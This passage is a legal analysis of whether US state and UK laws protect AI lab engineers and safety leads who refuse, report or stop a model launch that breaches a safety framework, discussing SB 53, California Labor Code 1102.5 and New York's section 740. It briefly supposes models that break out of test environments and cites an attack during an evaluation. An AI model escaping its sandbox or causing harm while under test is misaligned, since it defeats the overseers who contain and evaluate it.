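Some tasks will still be too remote from the launch for the law to protect a refusal. Starting the deployment is part of the launch on any sensible reading, and so is removing the access controls that keep the public out. Designing the launch advertisement or maintaining a data centre's cooling system is harder to count as part of it. Employees take a greater risk when they refuse tasks further removed from the act that breaks the promise.

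### What SB 1047 would have changed

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given employees a firmer legal basis for refusal. Its final text would have barred developers from releasing a covered model for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

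A launch that broke this prohibition would have violated a state statute regardless of what the company's own documents contained, so management could not have made the launch legal by deleting a safety test. The state eventually adopted SB 53, which relies on "policymaking and reporting" by developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

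Even if SB 1047 had become law, an engineer who overestimated the risk would have lost under subdivision (c), because a court would have had to decide whether the risk was in fact unreasonable. The ban on release also made an exception for training and evaluation. Other duties covered training, including a duty to build in the ability to shut a model down before starting to train it. An engineer who refused to start a run without that ability could have proved the violation fairly easily.

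### Dismissal against public policy

An employee who loses their job has a second possible claim, which California's courts developed themselves. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an oil company's sales representative said it had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court held that he could sue, because an employer may not use its power of dismissal to make an employee break the law. *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction for such claims, still uses refusal to take part in price fixing as its example.

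In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the same court extended the claim to policies in administrative regulations. Richard Green, a parts inspector at a company that supplied aircraft manufacturers, complained to his managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. Section 1102.5 did not yet cover complaints made only to an employer, but the court let him sue because federal aircraft safety regulations expressed a fundamental public policy. Green's case was about reporting, for which the court required only reasonably based suspicions.

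The law seems to protect a refusal only when the work is actually unlawful. When the California Court of Appeal considered Nosal-Tabor's public-policy claim, it looked for evidence that the tests she refused to perform were unlawful. This common-law claim would therefore probably not protect an engineer who was wrong about the law. It also covers only dismissal, not demotion. Its main advantage is that a jury can award punitive damages.

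The policy must be fundamental, benefit the public, have a basis in a constitution, statute or regulation, and have been well established by the time of the dismissal. An AI company might argue that SB 53 expresses no such policy because it only requires companies to follow their own documents. The trial court judge in Nosal-Tabor's case took a similar view of the nursing rules, finding that they "merely adopt the requirement for Standardized Procedures". The appeal court disagreed, noting that the rules were part of a licensing system that protected the public, that some breaches were crimes, and that section 1102.5(c) itself forbade retaliation for refusing to break them.

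An AI engineer could use most of that reasoning. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature referred to catastrophic risks and wrote that "collective safety" would depend partly on developers taking due care. Section 1102.5(c) applies to SB 53 as it does to the nursing rules. But SB 53 carries only civil penalties and is much newer than the law on nursing, so a company could plausibly argue that the policy is neither fundamental nor well established. A court that accepted the statutory claim would probably accept the public-policy claim too. Sanchez treated Killgore's public-policy claim as depending on his statutory claim and revived both.

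### The four employees under section 1102.5

In variant one, where the framework still contains the promise, subdivision (b) protects the analyst who tells the Attorney General well, even if the analyst is not a covered employee. Timing is also less of a problem than under SB 53. SpecPro argued that nobody could have broken the law before the environmental assessment was signed. Sanchez rejected this argument because it would let an employer escape liability by firing a whistleblower before completing the illegal act. The analyst should still be careful about handing over technical documents, since section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality.

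The engineer who declines to start the deployment has a strong claim under subdivision (c). The promise is definite, and the model is above the threshold. The safeguards have not passed the test, and the framework, as described, does not let management waive it. The engineer has clearly refused, and can identify the launch as the activity and section 22757.12 as the statute. If the company dismisses the engineer, the engineer can also bring the public-policy claim.

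The safety lead who withholds approval can make nearly the same case. Nejadian had also refused to give approvals, and the California Court of Appeal treated giving them as the activity he had refused to participate in. He lost because he could not show that the approvals were illegal. But his managers could approve the projects without him, so the court did not have to consider a refusal that stopped everyone else. The safety lead is probably safest declining to give personal approval while leaving the company free to ask someone else.

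The on-call engineer who stops the deployment after a colleague has started it has a weaker claim. Refusing to participate in a launch means staying out of it, but this engineer intervened to end it. A lawyer could argue that supervising the job is a form of participation, and that the engineer was entitled to stop supervising. That argument would protect the engineer for handing over the shift, but it is a stretch to apply it to the command that stopped the job. None of these cases extends subdivision (c) that far.

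In variant two, the company has lawfully removed the test, and subdivision (c) protects none of the three who refused or halted the launch. The public-policy claim also fails, because the danger alone does not breach any statute or regulation. The analyst can still rely on subdivision (b), but only with reasonable cause to believe that the launch breaks some law. An analyst who knows about the amendment and understands its effect would struggle to show reasonable cause.

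The staff could look for another law that the launch would break. The California Attorney General is using the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes against OpenAI for developing models without adequate safeguards. If the courts accept that theory, an engineer might argue that a reckless launch violates those statutes even when it complies with the company's framework. Until then, an engineer who refused on that basis would risk losing the job if the state's lawsuit failed.

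## Can a refusal count as a report, and what may the employer still punish?

The refusal clause in section 1102.5 protects an engineer only if the refused work would actually have been illegal. An engineer who explains the refusal may also be protected by subdivision (b) of the same section, which covers reports of suspected violations and requires only reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation. For example, an engineer who tells a manager "I won't start this deployment, because it breaks our framework" is both refusing the work and reporting a suspected violation of law.

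### What the engineer has to say

Subdivision (b) covers statements to a person with authority over the employee, so the manager who ordered the launch will normally qualify. Under the California Supreme Court ruling that Liu wrote, it does not matter if the manager already knows that the safeguards have not passed their test. Without that rule, explaining a refusal would give an engineer little protection, because whoever orders a launch usually knows at least as much about it as the engineer does.

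The content of the statement matters more. An engineer who refuses in silence, or says only "I'm not comfortable with this", gives the manager no information about a violation. A short written message that cites the promise in the framework, the missing test result and the order to launch would be much stronger.

Employees often refuse and report at the same time. Kruger (2022), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, describes a paint company's territory manager who did both. Wallen Lawson said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for. Shops that stocked it would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and the company would avoid buying it back. Lawson told the supervisor he refused to take part, and he sent two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline. The company later fired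 him. Kruger mentions the refusal among the facts but analyses the case under subdivision (b), as one about reporting.

### When the employer objects to the act and not the words

Legal protection for the engineer's statements does not necessarily cover the engineer's actions. A company can accept that the message about the framework was a protected disclosure but say that it dismissed the engineer for disobeying an instruction.

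*Bolton School v Evans*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 2006, shows how a court may draw that line. Michael Evans, who taught information technology, had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. According to a lawyer's note on the ruling (Barnett, 2006), he used a pupil's computer to disable some of the network's service accounts. The school gave him a formal warning. He resigned and claimed that the school had in effect dismissed him for disclosing a breach of its data protection duties.

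UK law protects a worker who makes a "disclosure". Evans had told a colleague that he would enter the system, had entered it, and had then told the headmaster that he had succeeded. His lawyer argued that all of this was a disclosure, since people can disclose things by acts as well as words, and that a warning for the break-in was therefore a warning for disclosing.

The court disagreed. It held that Parliament had not given the word "disclosure" any meaning beyond its ordinary one. The school had warned Evans for "irresponsible conduct", not for telling it that the system was insecure.

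The two sides disagreed on whether Evans had permission. Barnett writes that he had obtained it beforehand, while the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Barton v Royal Borough of Greenwich* (2015) describes the school as disciplining him for entering without authority. The tribunal adds that the school's view of the facts was mistaken but reasonable. An employee who believes he has permission to interfere with a system may therefore still lose if the employer reasonably believes he doesn't.

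Barton's own case was about disobedience. He worked for a London council and had emailed the UK's data protection regulator about a manager who he believed had sent hundreds of confidential documents to her home account. She had sent eleven, none of them inappropriate. The council told him not to contact the regulator again about the matter without his line manager's permission. He phoned the regulator anyway to ask what to do about that instruction, and the council dismissed him, partly for the call and partly for an unrelated letter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the call was not a disclosure, because he had asked for advice and provided no information, and that he could not combine it with the earlier email to make one protected act. An engineer who sends a careful report and then disobeys an order could likewise find that the report does not protect the disobedience.

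English courts have since applied this reasoning to much milder conduct. *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (Simler, 2022) concerned Ling Kong, a head of financial audit who warned that the bank was using a standard contract for a purpose it did not suit. She raised this with the bank's head of legal, who took it as an attack on her own competence and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong. The employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair on ordinary grounds but rejected the whistleblowing claim. It found that the bank had dismissed Kong mainly for questioning a colleague's professional awareness, not for raising the problem with the contract.

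The Court of Appeal let that finding stand. Simler held that an employee's conduct need not reach a particular level of seriousness before a tribunal may treat it as separate from the disclosure. The whistleblowing charity Protect's *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) called the decision worrying because an employer can now dismiss someone for how they raised a concern, even if they did so reasonably. Simler did say that tribunals should examine the employer's explanation with particular care where the employee's conduct was blameless or only ordinarily unreasonable.

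These rulings don't bind California courts, but section 1102.5(b) also protects "disclosing", so a company's lawyers could easily make the same argument. The two systems differ more on causation. A UK employee claiming dismissal for whistleblowing wins only if the disclosure was the main reason, while in California it can be one reason among several.

### Who has to prove what

Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, claims under section 1102.5 follow the same two steps as claims under SB 53. The employee must first show that protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer then has a same-decision defence if it can prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

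Some California courts had ignored this section and used an older test from discrimination law, under which the employee had to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Lawson lost under that test because the trial judge found too little evidence that his missed sales targets and poor evaluation scores were a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that the judge had used the wrong test. Kruger wrote that an employer with a genuine, lawful reason can still be liable if retaliation also contributed to the decision. The case then went back to the federal trial court, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

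The ruling especially helps people who refuse. Under the old test they would nearly always have lost, because the employer could truthfully say that the engineer disobeyed an instruction. Under section 1102.6 the engineer can concede that and still win by showing that the message about the framework also contributed to the punishment.

The second step is harder for the engineer. The outcome depends on what the company would have done if the employee "had not engaged in activities protected by Section 1102.5", and therefore on which of the engineer's two acts the law protects.

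If the launch was illegal, the law protects both the engineer's refusal and the explanation for it. The court therefore has to imagine an engineer who started the deployment as instructed and gave no such explanation. That engineer would not have been insubordinate, so the company can't use insubordination to justify the punishment.

If the launch was legal but the engineer reasonably thought otherwise, the law protects only the engineer's explanation for refusing, not the refusal itself. The court then has to consider whether the company would have dismissed an engineer who refused without mentioning any violation. Many companies would, and a company that can prove it would have done so has a defence. Lawson's case did not raise this point, but it seems to follow from the wording of the statute.

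The engineer could answer that the refusal and the explanation were one act, so a dismissal for refusing was not "independent" of the disclosure. A court might accept that argument where an employee refuses and explains why in the same sentence. But it might hesitate, because if every explained refusal counted as a disclosure, employees would need only a reasonable belief to refuse work, and the legislature left that standard out of the refusal clause.

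Even so, a handbook rule about following instructions would not be enough to show that the company would have dismissed the engineer for this refusal alone. The company will struggle to show that if its managers normally give unwanted tasks to someone else and take no further action. Records of how it treated earlier refusals and messages in which managers discussed the engineer's complaint would matter a great deal. A company with strong evidence may avoid a jury, since Kruger confirmed that employers can raise the same-decision defence before trial.

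### A dismissal with two explanations

In the engineer's case, everyone agrees about what happened. But often the employer gives a reason unrelated to the safety dispute, as OpenAI did when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

Beiermeister had opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual content. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. TechSpot says the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false".

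It is unclear from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed her. For a claim under section 1102.5, she would first need to show that she had reported a suspected violation of the law, and opposing a product is not enough to show that.

Suppose an executive in a similar dispute had done so. The timing would be some evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the executive over the colleague's complaint alone. The court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether those people knew about the executive's report, and what the company had done about similar complaints. The company would hold nearly all of that evidence. Both explanations could be partly true if the company received a genuine complaint and acted on it more eagerly because the executive had become inconvenient. Section 1102.6 allows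 for that possibility, but the company would still win if it could prove that it dismisses everyone who does what the colleague complained about.

Performance reviews raise a similar difficulty. After Lawson complained about his supervisor, that supervisor kept overseeing his evaluations and later recommended firing him. An AI company could likewise cite a safety researcher's poor reviews from the manager whose launch the researcher had tried to delay.

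### When raising problems is the job

Some employees are paid to find faults and hold up work. If one of them is fired for being too strict, the employer may argue that the employee was only doing their job, and doing it badly, rather than whistleblowing.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a version of that argument in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc* (Wright, 1984). Robert Mackowiak was a quality control inspector at a nuclear plant under construction in Washington state. When he found a part that did not meet federal specifications, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers had resolved the problem. He therefore had authority to halt work, as in the AI example.

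Mackowiak raised many problems inside the company, and in September 1981 he also spoke to inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In October the company gave him a written warning about his "negative and mistrustful attitude" on the same day that the commission's investigators discussed the allegations with it. In January 1982 the company had to cut staff. The union contract favoured longer-serving employees of equal ability, but the company ranked him below newer inspectors because of his attitude and laid him off. It never disputed his technical skill, and his manager wrote him a strong letter of recommendation.

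The court held that the nuclear industry's whistleblower law protected his internal complaints. Wright wrote that an employer may not dismiss inspectors "because they do their jobs too well". The company objected that it would have to keep abrasive and arrogant inspectors. Wright replied that the ruling protected only "competent and aggressive inspection work".

Wright thought that one incident "probably" did not merit protection. After a long dispute about inspectors' access to tool stores, Mackowiak had red-tagged one "without authority" while its attendant was away for half an hour. The Labor Department had not separated the protected parts of his "bad attitude" from the unprotected parts, so the court sent the case back. The employer bore the risk that the two could not be separated.

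Other courts at the time gave workers less protection. The Fifth Circuit had refused to protect an employee who only filed internal quality reports and had no contact with a government body, according to *Nunn v Duke Power* (1987), a later nuclear case. The Ninth Circuit also limited protection in 2016, when it rejected a nuclear worker's claim because his conduct had too little connection to "a concrete, ongoing safety concern", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

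California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", according to FindLaw's copy of the text. That wording took effect in January 2014, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, though Advocate's *This is not a race* notes that numerous California courts had already reached the same result. A safety researcher whose job is to report failed tests therefore has the same protection for reporting them as anyone else.

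But the wording refers to disclosing information. It does not protect every duty of a safety job, and a veto is a decision as well as information. A safety lead could cite Mackowiak's case to argue for broader protection, but only by analogy, because Wright relied heavily on federal regulations that required nuclear companies to give inspectors "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify quality problems. SB 53 does not require AI companies to appoint anyone with that kind of independence.

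### Laws that protect only "lawful acts"

Some whistleblower laws protect more than disclosure, but only if the employee's act was lawful. That condition can exclude an employee who stops a training run or a deployment without authority. An employee who has a password or a working command is not entitled to use it for every purpose. Interfering with an employer's systems against its instructions may break computer misuse law or make the employee liable for the damage, depending on the jurisdiction and the facts.

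A good motive does not necessarily help, because the condition applies to the act, not the reason for it. An employee may break the law by ending a run even if the employer is breaking the law by continuing it. Some cases would be arguable, for instance if the employee broke an internal rule but no statute. An employee who wants to rely on such a law is much safer reporting the run, or declining to work on it, than ending it.

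### The engineer, the safety lead and the on-call engineer

The engineer who declines to start the deployment gains a second protection by sending the manager a message explaining why. In variant one, where the framework still contains the promise, the refusal clause should protect the refusal even without that message. If a judge reads the framework differently and finds the launch legal, the engineer can still rely on the message. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed anyone who declined the task, which may be difficult if a colleague started the deployment an hour later and the refusal did the company almost no harm.

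In variant two, where the company has lawfully removed the test, an engineer who knows about the change has no violation to report. SB 53 may still protect a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic danger, but the company can argue that it punished the refusal, not the warning.

The safety lead is in a similar position but has the advantage of a written record. Launch procedures often require reasons, so a lead who withholds approval will usually have to write down which requirement the launch fails. In variant one that record is a disclosure, even though writing it is part of the job. The company may overrule the lead without retaliating, because that changes the decision without punishing the person. If it dismisses the lead, it will probably complain of poor judgement or inflexibility, as Mackowiak's employer and Kong's colleagues did. The lead's best evidence would be praise for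 the same strictness in earlier reviews.

The on-call engineer's position depends largely on whether they had authority to stop the job. Suppose the company's written instructions allowed on-call staff to stop a deployment that looked unsafe, and the engineer stopped the job and reported the breach of the framework to a manager. Section 1102.5 still doesn't clearly protect the stop, but it does protect the report. To justify a dismissal, the company would have to convince a court that, even without the report, it would have dismissed the engineer for following its own instructions.

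An engineer with no such authority would have the same protection for sending the same report. But the company would have a much better defence, because most employers would dismiss anyone who shut down an important system against orders, whatever they had said about it. Attaching the report to the command that stops the job would probably not help. Evans made a similar argument about the school's network, but the court treated the break-in and the disclosure as separate acts.

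## Is refusal protected when the work is dangerous but lawful?

In variant two of the example, the company has lawfully removed the safety test from its framework, so the launch breaks no law. California protects a refusal only if the refused work is illegal, so the engineer who declines to start the deployment has no claim there. New York and New Jersey also protect some refusals of lawful work. New Jersey's rule came from the case of a doctor who refused to work on a drug.

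### The doctor and the saccharin

*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1980, concerned Grace Pierce, a physician who ran one of three main sections of Ortho's medical research department. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid diarrhoea treatment for infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But the marketing division apparently told the team to go ahead with the original formula, and everyone except Pierce agreed.

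Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project. She felt that the company was demoting her, so she resigned and sued. The judges assumed in her favour that she had lost her job because of the dispute over the drug.

The court used Pierce's case to create an exception to at-will employment. An employer in New Jersey could no longer dismiss an employee for refusing to do something that would violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Such a policy could come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a profession's code of ethics, so the exception could in principle cover work that no statute forbids. But six of the seven justices held that Pierce had not met the test, and she lost without a trial.

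Her own evidence was part of the problem. She testified that saccharin was "controversial", not harmful, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer conceded that she did not intend to ask a jury to decide whether the drug was safe. Justice Pollock, writing for the majority, saw only a difference of medical opinion and thought courts should not settle debatable scientific questions unless the research violated a clear public policy.

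Nobody was about to take the drug, either. Ortho had not yet filed the required application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would then have 30 days to block tests on humans. Pollock concluded that Pierce "could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work on loperamide".

The majority also found Pierce's source of public policy, the doctor's promise in the Hippocratic oath to do no harm, too vague. Pollock wrote that such general language does not forbid research that involves no human tests and cannot lead to them without the government's approval. He also warned that "chaos would result" if a single doctor could decide by individual conscience whether a project should continue.

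Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial under it. He listed several detailed codes on medical experiments she could have relied on, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code. He doubted that FDA approval was a sufficient safeguard, because the agency might never learn that a safer formula was possible. He also objected to making employees wait until harm was close, since an employer could then time its conduct to prevent dissent.

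Pashman also objected that the majority had treated Pierce's refusal to work on the project as a demand for a veto over it. He wrote that she was not "claiming the right to halt" the project. Ortho had continued it by reassigning staff.

### Would an AI researcher do better than Pierce?

Suppose a researcher refuses to start a training run that the company's framework allows, because they think the resulting model will be dangerous. The researcher could avoid Pierce's mistake by arguing that the model is dangerous, not merely controversial, and offering test results and expert witnesses as evidence. But the company would call its own experts, and a court that followed Pollock would be reluctant to choose between them.

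The majority's reliance on the FDA applies poorly to AI. Ortho needed the government's permission before testing the drug on anyone, whereas SB 53 lets a developer train and release a model without such permission. If the company has removed its own safety test, there may be no later check.

The company could still argue that a training run, like an application to the FDA, hurts nobody by itself, because managers can test the finished model and decide not to release it. That is a fair point about many runs, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a model can do harm before its developer releases it. A researcher who could show that this run carried that risk would have a better answer than Pierce had.

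The researcher's biggest difficulty is pointing to a public policy that supports the refusal. Unlike doctors, AI researchers need no licence. Medicine also has detailed codes on when to stop an experiment, while AI research has no code with the standing of the Declaration of Helsinki. The closest statute, SB 53, lets the company change its framework, so the company would argue that legislators had left the decision to developers, much as Pollock thought they had left drug research to responsible managers and the FDA.

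Under the court-made rule alone, the researcher would probably lose. A safety lead who withheld a required approval would have an even weaker case, because Pashman's reply to the majority would not apply. Ortho could replace Pierce and continue, but when a required approval is withheld, nobody can continue until someone overrules that decision.

### What New Jersey added by statute

In 1986 New Jersey's legislature built on Pierce's case by passing the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The act, as published by FindLaw, protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or fraudulent. It also covers an activity that the employee reasonably believes is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

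New Jersey's statute protects employees who object to or refuse work on public-policy grounds, but its clause on disclosure does not include those grounds. An employee there may therefore have more protection for refusing lawful but dangerous work than for reporting it to a public body, although reporting usually has more protection than refusing. Complaining to a manager will often count as objecting, so the gap mainly affects reports to outsiders.

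The leading case on this trigger is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). Myron Mehlman, Mobil's director of toxicology, gave a talk in Tokyo in 1989 to managers at its Japanese subsidiary. By his account, one of them told him that the subsidiary's regular petrol contained more than 5% benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. He told them to reduce the benzene or stop selling the petrol. Mobil suspended him from his laboratory soon after he returned and then dismissed him, citing a conflict of interest over his wife's publishing company. A jury awarded him nearly $7 million.

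Japan did not ban petrol with that much benzene until 1991. But the Japanese Petroleum Association, a trade body the subsidiary belonged to, had adopted a voluntary guideline limiting benzene to 5%. The court held that this guideline, together with the scientific evidence and other regulations on benzene, established a clear mandate of public policy. The guideline's practical effect was "essentially equivalent" to government regulation because members considered themselves bound by it.

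Mehlman had to reasonably believe that the practice was harmful and that it was substantially likely to conflict with some recognised source of public policy. He did not need to have the guideline in mind when he objected. Justice Stein wrote that the purpose of the act was not "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". But a judge must still find that the policy exists, and an employee's reasonable belief that it does is not enough.

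In variant two, an AI engineer in New Jersey could use this ruling if other developers had committed to the safety test that the company deleted. The engineer would argue that the test had become an industry rule, regardless of the company's own framework. The argument has weaknesses. Mobil offered no evidence that petrol with more than 5% benzene was safe, whereas an AI company would dispute the danger. Mobil's witnesses also accepted that the guideline was binding, while AI companies reserve the right to change their commitments and have done so. Two justices dissented even in Mehlman's case, partly because they thought a private association's limit reflected company policy, not public policy.

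Other New Jersey decisions that Stein summarised show the limits of the protection. One court found that a nurse's objections to giving dialysis to a terminally ill patient were personal, and rejected her claim. Another rejected the claim of a blood-bank supervisor who had destroyed blood samples, allegedly in protest at the hospital's poor system for identifying them. That court found that the hospital had fired the supervisor for destroying the samples, not for objecting to the system.

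A company could cite the supervisor's case against an on-call engineer who stops a deployment in protest. The engineer could answer that stopping a deployment is less drastic than destroying samples, since a colleague can restart it. But stopping it still goes beyond declining to take part, and the statute protects only objecting and refusing.

The safety lead has a better precedent in *Lippman v. Ethicon*, in which the New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act also protects employees whose job is to raise safety problems. According to the law firm McCarter & English's notes on the case (2019), an employee must show a reasonable belief that the employer was violating a law or a clear mandate of public policy. The safety lead would still have to identify the policy that the launch violated.

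### New York protects refusal over danger alone

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law forbids retaliation against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It doesn't require the engineer to find a public policy.

The word "such" in the refusal clause refers back to the disclosure clause, which covers activity that the employee reasonably believes is "in violation of law, rule or regulation" or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". On the natural reading, the refusal clause covers both kinds of activity and applies the same standard of belief to both. An engineer may therefore refuse lawful work that they reasonably believe poses such a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong.

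The section's history supports this reading. The earlier text, in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered refusal to participate in a practice "in violation of a law, rule or regulation". The legislature removed those words from the refusal clause when it rewrote the section in 2021, so a company arguing that the clause still covers only violations of law would be asking a court to restore them.

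The engineer in variant two would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Unlike SB 53, the section sets no minimum number of deaths, but a general belief that advanced AI threatens humanity would probably be too vague. Suppose instead that the new model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and the filter meant to block them failed its test. The engineer could then explain who might use the model, what they could do with it and why the filter would not stop them. Even if the company's experts thought the risk small, the company would have to persuade the court that no reasonable engineer could have disagreed with them.

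Refusing to work on a training run is harder to defend on this basis. The harm usually depends on later decisions to release the model and on what other people do with it, so a company could argue that the run itself poses no specific danger. The engineer's case is stronger if the danger arises during training, for example because the model will have access to outside systems and earlier versions have broken out of their test environments.

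Section 740 applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", which helps the safety lead. Declining to approve the launch counts as refusing to participate in it, and the wording doesn't require that others be able to proceed without the employee. A court might still share the concern in Pollock about giving one employee a veto, and there is no known decision on an AI launch. As in California, the lead would be safer refusing personal approval while leaving the company free to get it from someone else.

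The section is less useful to the on-call engineer, because ending a deployment that a colleague started goes beyond refusing to participate. A lawyer might argue that ending it was a form of objection, but the company could cite the case of the destroyed blood samples, which is persuasive but not binding in New York.

Several other features of section 740 favour employees who refuse:

- It covers individual contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.
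- An employee must normally give the employer a chance to correct a problem before telling a public body, but that condition doesn't apply to refusing.
- A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

The employer has a defence if it acted on grounds "other than the employee's exercise of any rights protected by this section". Insubordination should not count as such a ground when the employee's only disobedience was a protected refusal. The court may order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

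### States that require a breach of law

Florida is much stricter. Its private-sector whistleblower act protects an employee who refuses to participate in a practice "which is in violation of a law, rule, or regulation". Florida's appeal courts disagreed about whether a reasonable belief in the violation was enough until the Florida Supreme Court settled the question in *Gessner v. Southern Company* in May 2026.

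Clint Gessner, a welder mechanic at a power plant, said that Gulf Power had fired him for objecting to unsafe practices. The company said it had fired him for using racially disparaging language in a meeting, after several earlier reprimands. The court held that an employee must prove that the practice was illegal "by definition", and that a reasonable belief that it was illegal is not enough. Gessner lost because he had shown that he raised safety concerns but not that any of the practices broke the law.

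The ruling did help employees in one respect, by holding that they may refuse an illegal order before anyone carries it out. This matters a great deal to AI engineers, who will nearly always refuse before the launch. Chief Justice Muñiz agreed that Gessner should lose but would not have decided whether the violation must already have happened, a point he thought could raise difficult questions.

A footnote to the opinion illustrates how strict the rule is with the example of an employee who refuses to empty barrels into a waterway because they believe the barrels hold hazardous waste. If the barrels turn out to hold only water, and no other law forbids emptying them, the act does not protect the refusal. Nor would it protect an engineer who refused to release a model in the mistaken belief that the release was illegal.

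Texas has a still narrower rule, which its Supreme Court created in 1985 in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck*. A deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to illegally pump a boat's bilges into the water. The court let him sue, but limited the claim to employees fired solely for refusing to commit an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. An AI company in Texas could defeat such a claim by showing that it had another genuine reason for the dismissal. Even in variant one, a launch that broke the company's framework would not support a claim on its own, because SB 53 imposes only civil penalties.

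Illinois once required an actual violation as well. Its earlier refusal clause, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited*, protected employees only if the work they turned down "would result in a violation" of state or federal law. Since January 2025, the clause has required only a "good faith belief" that participating would result in a violation. That protects an employee who is honestly mistaken about the law, but not one who accepts that the work is lawful and refuses because it is dangerous. The same amendments protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the legislature considered danger but included it only for disclosures.

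The table compares these rules for an engineer who declines to start the deployment in variant two.

| State | What the refused work must be | Does the law protect a mistaken belief? | Result in variant two |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Illegal, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, if reasonable | Probably protected |
| New Jersey | Illegal, fraudulent or contrary to a clear mandate of public policy | Yes, if reasonable, but a judge must find that the policy exists | Protected only if the engineer can identify such a policy |
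| Illinois | Illegal | Yes, if in good faith | Not protected if the engineer knows the launch is lawful |
| California | Illegal | No, on the case law so far | Not protected |
| Florida | Illegal | No | Not protected |
| Texas | Illegal and subject to criminal penalties | No | Not protected |

The standard of belief can still matter if the engineer refuses without knowing that management has removed the test. A state that protects mistaken beliefs about the law could protect that refusal, but only if breaking the promise would have been illegal under a law that the state's refusal clause covers.

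### Do the newer AI laws help?

State laws written for frontier AI have added almost no protection for employees who refuse work. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has no whistleblower section, so AI staff in New York have to rely on section 740, which protects refusal better than anything in SB 53. Section 740 covers violations of any state law, so a breach of the RAISE Act can support a refusal under it.

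Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's own frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as modelled largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the whistleblower section closely follows California's. It protects covered employees for "disclosing" a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and doesn't mention refusing or stopping work. The bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes that change as protecting good-faith disclosures.

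The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* helps refusers indirectly by requiring large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks from 1 January 2028. The general refusal clause will then protect an engineer in Illinois who refuses work they honestly believe breaks the framework, even if they have misread it. In California, the same engineer would be protected only if they were right. The whistleblower section takes effect a year before the new duty, on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

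Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, and the auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The audit report could help an engineer prove that a refusal was well founded, although it may appear months after the dismissal. But like SB 53, the Illinois law lets a company amend its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later. The audit therefore doesn't help an engineer in variant two who knows about the amendment.

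Legislators in Utah and Colorado also proposed whistleblower protections for AI workers, but neither Utah's HB 286 (2026) nor Colorado's HB25-1212 (2025) became law.

### Which state's law applies?

Because state laws differ so much, an engineer's protection may depend on where they work. Suppose the company in the example is based in San Francisco and the engineer works in its New York office. Section 740 defines an employer as any firm with at least one employee, and it doesn't require the firm to be based in New York. A court would most likely apply New York law because the engineer works there and would lose the job there.

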